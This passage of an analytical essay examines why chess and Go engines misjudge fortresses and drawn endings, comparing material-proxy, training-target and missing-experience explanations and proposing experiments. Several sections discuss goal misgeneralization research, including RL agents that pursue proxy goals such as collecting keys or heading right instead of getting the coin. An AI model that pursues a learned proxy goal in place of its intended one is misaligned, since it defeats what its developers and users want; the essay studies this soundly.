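The project hoped that relabelling would make value estimates more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have published estimates for drawn endings with and without it. Test30 alone can't show the effect of relabelling, because it also started from a different kind of random network and used a different schedule of learning rates (the size of the adjustments that training makes). Relabelling happens after the games are over, so it would be fairly easy to test separately by training two networks on identical games, one with the original results and one with the corrected ones.

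By June 2019 the project had extended relabelling to seven-piece positions in T40.T8.610, a network branched from its main run at the time. That network beat Stockfish by 53½ to 46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 15th season, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. But the branch had also lowered its learning rate before the main run did. After the main run lowered its own, the project wrote that it was "not clear" which was stronger.

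Any gain in strength may be too small to detect easily in matches. In the discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020), the user glbchess64 estimated that letting Leela consult tablebases during games added only about 10 Elo points. Better training labels for the same endings could still help Leela judge the positions that lead to them, but no one has measured this.

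The user carldaman complained that a recent test30 network took as long as possible to win with king and queen against king. Another user called this a side effect of relabelling and reported that Leela shuffled its pieces until the fifty-move limit was near, then won. This kind of tablebase label is the same for a win in three moves and a win in forty, so the network doesn't learn to prefer the quicker one. But ordinary game results don't record the length of a win either, and nobody tested whether relabelling caused the delays.

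Leela still had this habit in 2020, when the programmer Oliver Brausch posted a game it had played against Stockfish 11 (Brausch (2020), in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*). On move 143, with a rook and knight against a bare king, Leela let the king take the knight. It checkmated 97 single moves later, three short of the fifty-move rule's limit, although a rook can force mate within 16 moves by each side. Its evaluation fell from about +70 pawns just after the capture to +7 as the move counter approached 80. Leela evidently took the counter into account, even in an ending it was certain to win with sensible play.

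The project tried to speed up such wins by using tablebase distances to favour quicker moves in the policy's training, but disabled this because it interfered with another change. It later added an output that predicts how many moves are left in the game.

Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes the rescorer, a tool for processing training games that won't run without tablebase files. This suggests that relabelling had become routine by then. The strong network in the Alberta tests came from T60, a run the project began after its 2019 post, so it probably learned from relabelled games too. It is less clear whether later runs, such as the one Leela Chess Zero dates to April 2022, use the same procedure.

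### Fortresses that these changes don't reach

Relabelling doesn't improve the labels for a fortress with many pieces. If the fortress holds, the game is drawn with more than seven pieces still on the board, and its label of 0 is already right. If the defender makes a mistake and the attacker breaks through, the first look-up comes after the mistake and confirms the win, so every drawn position before it keeps the wrong label. Simkin made much the same point in 2018, writing that Leela would learn special cases from tablebases but would still give +3 in drawn endings with many pieces.

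Relabelling training positions with the partial eight-piece tablebase from Lichess would extend coverage from seven pieces to eight, but it would still leave out the locked positions in which Stockfish went wrong against Leela.

Random counters don't have this limit, because the draw comes from the rules of chess rather than a table. The counter can start at 90 in a locked position with 20 pieces as easily as in one with six. But someone has to supply the positions, and Ender's starting positions were all endgames. Kappe warned that Ender 62 became unreliable when there were too many pieces on the board.

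Relabelling only corrects the results of games that Leela has already played, so it cannot add a kind of fortress that never arises in self-play, however good the tablebases are. Starting games from chosen positions can fill such gaps, as it did for AlphaZero on the Penrose positions, but only if the trainer knows which kinds of fortress are missing.

Kappe reports in *Ender128-80 Released* that training for later versions of Ender automatically picked out positions the network evaluated wrongly and used them more often than others. He calls the result the strongest Ender up to that time, but doesn't explain how training identified the errors. A tablebase makes errors easy to identify in the positions it covers. For positions with too many pieces for a tablebase, Christopher Burton, in the discussion that 123 started, proposed comparing the network's first estimate with the value after a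 normal search and training on positions where the two differ greatly. This should work for tactical oversights, but not for a fortress where the search value is as wrong as the network's estimate.

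## Material, training target or missing experience: comparing the explanations

Changing the training games can bring an engine's estimates of drawn endings closer to the truth, but that improvement is consistent with all three explanations. Training on new games gives the network more examples, teaches the engine to defend better, and penalizes estimates that follow material. Distinguishing the explanations requires cases where their predictions differ.

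### What each explanation predicts

| Position | Material proxy | Training target | Missing experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress that is easy to hold | Estimate favours the side with more material | Estimate close to a draw | Wrong if such fortresses were rare in training |
| Draw that needs many only-moves | Estimate favours the side with more material | Estimate favours the attacker, as the engine's own games do | Wrong if such draws were rare in training |
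| Win with level material | Estimate close to a draw | Too low where the engine often misses the win | Wrong if such wins were rare in training |
| Equally common draws with a larger lead | Larger error | Same error, unless the defence is harder | Same error |

An imperfect training target can't explain errors in easy fortresses such as the Penrose position, where an engine's own games would nearly all end in draws. It is an equally poor explanation of Stockfish's high scores late in game 189. (Stockfish's network learns partly or wholly from another engine's scores, so it may have copied its error from them.)

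A plain piece count can't explain the Chessformer's response to the missing pawn or Leela's estimates in the rook ending. A forecast of future material doesn't fit the Chessformer's estimate for game 189 either.

Missing experience fits the widest range of cases, including AlphaZero's improvement with training and Leela's trouble with whichever result was less common in an ending, but it doesn't predict the direction of an error. A network that was never trained on locked positions could evaluate one as a win for either side. Another factor must determine which side it favors, and material is an obvious candidate because it predicts the result in most other positions.

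One comparison suggests that learned evaluations rely on material less than handwritten ones. Zahavy and colleagues also gave the Penrose set to Stockfish, with 20 minutes per position. Version 8, which uses piece values set by its programmers, solved 32%, and version 15, which uses a neural network, solved 57%. But version 15 also searches better, and calling every position a draw would have scored 87%.

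### Splitting the error

The difference between a value estimate and the tablebase result has two parts:

v - V\* = (v - V^pi) + (V^pi - V\*)

The first part is the network's error about the engine's own games, and the second comes from imperfect play in those games. Suppose that White is a rook ahead in a drawn position and the network gives White +0.70. The engine then plays both sides 200 times, and White wins 40 games and draws 160. The self-play result is +0.20, so

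0.70 - 0 = (0.70 - 0.20) + (0.20 - 0) = 0.50 + 0.20

Imperfect play accounts for 0.20 of the error. The other 0.50 is an error even if the network's value is read as a forecast of the self-play result. With 200 games, chance typically shifts that result by about 0.03, far too little to explain the 0.50.

In the 2018 test of king and two bishops against king, for example, Leela's estimate was +0.6, its self-play result was about +0.7 and the perfect-play result was +1. Of the total error of -0.4, -0.1 came from the network and -0.3, about three-quarters, came from imperfect play due to random moves in the training games. The -0.1 could largely be chance, as only 100 games were played.

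The two parts of the error can also cancel. If the attacker wins 45% of the games from a drawn position and the network gives 0, an error of -0.45 about the engine's games offsets the +0.45 from imperfect play. The estimate then matches the tablebase, so the network would pass a test against the tablebase alone.

For networks that learn from relabelled games, the formula should use the average label instead of V^pi. The average label is their training target, and it lies closer to V\* than the self-play result does. With V^pi, a network that had learned its labels perfectly would appear to make errors.

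The split separates the training target from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other, because the material proxy and missing experience both produce an error in v - V^pi. The parts also influence each other. An engine that rates all of a defender's moves as lost will choose among them badly and lose more often, which raises V^pi. Some of the error from imperfect play may therefore come from the value network's own error.

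### How little a rare draw costs

The training loss suggests why a network might learn almost everything about an ending except its draws. Haque gives the results for all positions with a queen against a rook (KQkr): the queen's side wins 80.7%, the rook's side wins 15.7% and 3.5% are draws. Suppose that a network evaluates every decisive position correctly but calls every draw a win. Its error is 1 in each draw and 0 everywhere else, so its mean squared error is

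0.035 × (1 - 0)^2 + 0.965 × 0 = 0.035

The table compares this with other ways of evaluating the ending, assuming perfect play and equally common positions.

| What the network can tell apart | Its estimates for the queen's side | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the pieces | +0.65 everywhere | 0.54 |
| The rook's wins from the rest | -1 for the rook's wins, +0.96 for the rest | 0.034 |
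| Wins for either side, with draws called wins | -1 or +1 | 0.035 |
| All three results | -1, 0 or +1 | 0 |

A network that uses only which pieces are on the board has an error of at least 0.54. Learning to identify the rook's wins, many of which come from capturing a queen, removes over 90% of that error. Learning to identify the draws is probably harder and removes only the last 0.034.

The second row also shows how much the material proxy and missing experience can overlap. A network that can't distinguish the draws from the queen's wins does best by giving both +0.96, the average result across all of them. It would then appear to value a queen over a rook regardless of the result.

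In practice the drawn positions may matter even less. If the side with the queen mistakenly draws 5% of its won positions in training, those mistakes add about 0.038 to the loss, more than all the truly drawn positions do. And if one training position in 1,000 comes from this ending, evaluating its drawn positions as wins adds only 0.000035 to the average loss over all positions.

A network could still learn these draws, even though misjudging them adds little to its training error. Each one it meets in training pushes its estimate down strongly, and Leela's raw policy already holds 98% of the KQkr draws it could lose. But the policy learns from the moves search prefers, so it gets a separate training target in every position, whatever the result of the game, while the value network learns only from the result. The calculation also uses tablebase shares, and the shares in training games could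 be quite different, since players often enter an ending on purpose when it saves them from losing.

Draws with a rook against a knight (KRkn) should be much easier to learn than draws in KQkr. They make up 71.8% of the ending, so calling them all wins would incur a penalty of 0.718, about 20 times the penalty in KQkr. But the rook's side is only two points ahead, so the material proxy also predicts smaller errors in KRkn.

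Pawn against bishop (KPkb) would make a better test. In Haque's figures, the pawn's side wins 14.9% of the positions, the bishop's side wins almost none, and the rest are draws. Yet the bishop's side is two points ahead on material. Training games would include hardly any wins for the bishop's side from this ending, so an estimate clearly in its favour would be strong evidence for the material proxy.

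### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Whether any of these errors is goal misgeneralization depends on the engine's behaviour as well as its estimates. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test based on how a trained agent behaves in a new environment. The test compares how probable that behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed routine without a goal. The agent meets the definition if it earns low reward and its behaviour is more probable under the first assumption.

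Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions for an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, and some proxy must correlate with the intended reward in training but not later. Chess meets both conditions, with material as the proxy. They expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler or give more frequent feedback than the real goal, and material fits this description because it can change on any move, while the result comes only once per game. But they stress that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

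One of their experiments closely resembles the worry about chess. An agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys are useful only for opening chests, much as extra material is useful only for winning.

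Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define this as being able to learn the task there quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. If the system can't, they call it a capability failure. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with another goal, though it doesn't need to represent that other goal internally.

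### Does a wrong estimate in a fortress qualify?

Misjudging a fortress can affect the result before the fortress exists. Suppose that White can either win by giving up a pawn to open the board, or take a queen and allow Black to lock the position. An engine playing White takes the queen, avoids every trap for the next 100 moves and draws. It has played skilfully but lost half a point, and it has behaved just as an engine that aimed to collect material would. If a little extra training taught it to open the board instead, it would satisfy both definitions.

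Some games look like this, but none fits fully. The engines that took Hazai's queen had handwritten piece values, so any preference for material came from their programmers. Langosco and colleagues treat such a mistake in specifying the goal as a separate problem. Stockfish had only a neural evaluation when it let Leela give up its queen and close the board in 2025, but nobody has proved that Stockfish had a winning position before that.

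Once a fortress is in place, the case for goal misgeneralization mostly disappears, because the engine's behaviour is consistent with playing for the best result even when its estimates are wrong. The attacker can force no more than a draw, so an engine that shuffles its pieces for fifty moves achieves the intended goal as well as possible. So does an engine that defends the Penrose position perfectly while evaluating it as lost.

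The value estimate is also a prediction of the result rather than a preference. In a search, no amount of material can outweigh an actual mate or draw. In the 2020 game with a rook and knight against a bare king, Leela gave up the knight and still delivered mate. It would have kept the knight if it had been playing for material itself.

A defender of the goal-misgeneralization reading could reply that Langosco and colleagues do apply the idea to value estimates. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far end of the level. They then examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They concluded that the critic had learned to assign high value to the wrong thing.

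But the agent's moves didn't follow the critic. The critic gave its highest values to positions in front of the end wall. When the researchers made it possible to walk through the wall, the agent did so in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The policy, which chose the moves, had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. In chess, the policy and value networks might likewise learn different substitutes for winning, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. The two are more closely tied in AlphaZero and Leela than in this agent, because the search uses both.

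### Correction by practice and by search

Practice can correct a misgeneralized goal as well as a false belief, so an error that disappears with practice could have been either. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters they protected against were gone. Its training episodes had been too short for it to see many levels without monsters, and longer episodes fixed the behaviour.

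AlphaZero's improvement on the Penrose set also doesn't prove that it could already judge those positions. Zahavy and colleagues started half of its training games from the positions in their two puzzle sets, so each position began roughly one game in 140. Over a whole training run, that is far more practice than the quick adjustment Shah and colleagues have in mind, so by their definition the original errors may have been failures of capability. A short period of extra training on the finished network would be a better test.

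Correction by search is stronger evidence of a false belief, because search leaves the network unchanged and only gives the engine more information about where its moves lead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the related argument that, for agents that plan ahead, a better model of each action's consequences should reduce capability failures but could worsen goal misgeneralization if the agent judges outcomes by a biased standard. Such an agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

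A chess engine can already compute the exact position that follows each move, so the closest equivalent to giving it more information is a larger search. In the rook ending and the pawn race, more simulations eventually led Leela to a winning move, as expected if its goal was to win. In the ending with king, queen and rook against king and queen (KQRkq), more search made Leela's choice worse for tens of thousands of simulations before improving it. In a fortress, a larger search mostly returns the network's original evaluation, so an engine that misjudges its winning chances would behave almost identically to one that prefers material.

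On the existing evidence, the errors look more like wrong predictions than wrong goals. A further test could use tablebase wins in which a capture leads to a draw but a quiet move keeps the win. The case for goal misgeneralization would be much stronger if a neural engine often captured in these positions, even when a short search could find the draw, and a little training stopped it from doing so.

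### Similar mistakes in Go

If material were the main cause of these errors, we might expect fewer of them in a game without piece values. In Go, players place identical stones to surround territory, and the higher score wins. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared the strongest open-source Go program, which builds on AlphaZero's method, with one that solves certain endgames exactly. Their 22 main problems come from a mathematics book on Go. In each, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play.

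KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of these problems without search and in 74% with a search of 100 visits. On 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, it scored 94% without search and 98% with it, but many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while the main problems have only one or two. When KataGo played against the exact solver starting from positions in this easier set, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

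As the search limit rose from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first improved and then fell. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo found one of them after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing move, and it continued to give losing moves high chances of winning. In another, it gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, including the only winning one, and eventually used nearly all its visits on a losing move.

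These mistakes are much like Leela's, so a network can mislead its search without using piece values. Husna and Müller found many of them in endgames with long corridors of similar value, and concluded that the network hadn't learned the correct relative values of the moves there. That fits the missing-experience explanation fairly well. But they also report that KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move, which looks rather like a material proxy. Captures do earn points in Go, so KataGo misjudged how much the capture was worth.

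The training target could also explain some of the estimates. If KataGo usually missed the only winning move in its own games, a win rate below 40% would be a reasonable forecast. Husna and Müller suggest measuring the error in KataGo's win rates separately for winning and losing moves. In theory, the win rates should be near 100% for winning moves and 0% for losing ones. Those values assume perfect play, so researchers would also need KataGo's self-play results to tell how much of the error came from the network.

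### Chess transformers in unfamiliar positions

Missing experience doesn't always lead to bad play. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about half a billion positions. They first removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, and every position with two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on such positions:

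| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |

The network nearly always followed the rules, but it agreed with Stockfish much less often in most of the unfamiliar positions. Some of that drop may not reflect worse play, because with 15 knights White probably has many winning moves, and Stockfish's top choice is only one of them. The puzzles are a fairer comparison because they usually have a single good move, and there the unfamiliar pieces lowered the network's score by less than three percentage points.

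A network can handle positions that were absent from its training if what it has learned still applies. A third queen, for example, moves and attacks like the other two. Fortresses are harder because they contradict what the network has learned from ordinary positions, where an extra queen nearly always helps. A lack of examples should therefore cause larger errors in fortresses than in positions that are merely strange.

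The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything, so material really is Black's goal. Mészáros and colleagues report that the network learned as Black that captures are good. They give 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 as Black, but their results table implies 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colours. Black also won 61% of the games between the other engines in the tournament, so the network's better record as Black is about what one would expect from the colours alone.

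These tests bear only indirectly on fortresses. The network learned to imitate moves and has no value output, so it could capture at the right moments without estimating who was winning.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would measure the network's error about its own games and ask whether it grows with material among positions that were equally common in training. Leela would be a good subject because the project is open source. The experiment could run as follows:

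1. Take 2,000 drawn tablebase positions in which one side is between 1 and 13 points ahead. Set the half-move counter to 0, and keep the positions in which every move draws.
2. Record the value estimate v before search, from the point of view of the side with more material.
3. Play 100 games from each position under the network's training conditions, and take the average result as V^pi.
4. Count the similar positions, n, in the network's training games.
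5. With M as the material lead in points, find the numbers a, b and c that best fit

v - V^pi = a + b × M + c × log(1 + n)

b is how much the error grows with each point of material when n stays the same. If b were 0.05, a lead of nine points would add 0.45 to the error. If the network uses material as a proxy for winning, b should be clearly above 0. If it lacks experience with similar positions, b should be close to 0 and c should be negative, so the error shrinks as such positions become more common. If the training target causes the error, v - V^pi should be close to 0 throughout, while V^pi is well above 0.

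The self-play would take only 200,000 games, compared with the 500 million used to train the 2024 Chessformer. With 100 games per position, chance would typically shift each self-play result by at most 0.05, as long as the side with less material hardly ever wins, and much of this variation would average out over the sample.

Counting similar positions would be the hard part. A count of every position in the same ending would be misleading, because a network's training data could include millions of KQkr wins and hardly any draws. The count should include only positions with the same result and, where there are pawns, a similar pawn structure. Draws with a large material lead also tend to be rare, so separating b from c would require a sample that includes common draws with a large lead and rare draws with a small one.

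A smaller test could vary the goal and the proxy separately, as Langosco and colleagues did with the critic. In the corner fortress with the wrong rook's pawn, moving White's bishop to the other colour of square turns the draw into a win without changing the material. Adding a second white pawn on the a-file instead gives White more material, but the position is still a draw. If a network tracks winning, its evaluation should change a lot with the bishop's colour and hardly at all with the extra pawn.

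Changing how a network is trained would give better evidence of what causes the errors than either measurement. Researchers could start 2% of the self-play games from a few kinds of drawn positions in which one side has much more material, train a second network without those starting positions, and test both networks on these kinds and on others. If the added games reduced errors only on the kinds used in training, the network would have learned those exceptions but nothing general about when extra material fails to win.

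The comparison of v with V^pi doesn't require a tablebase, so it would also work on locked positions with 20 pieces.

None of the Alberta, DeepMind or Chessformer studies reports this experiment. Haque suggests two parts of it as future work, but not the self-play games that would connect them. The closest test so far is the 2018 one with two bishops, but that ending is a win.
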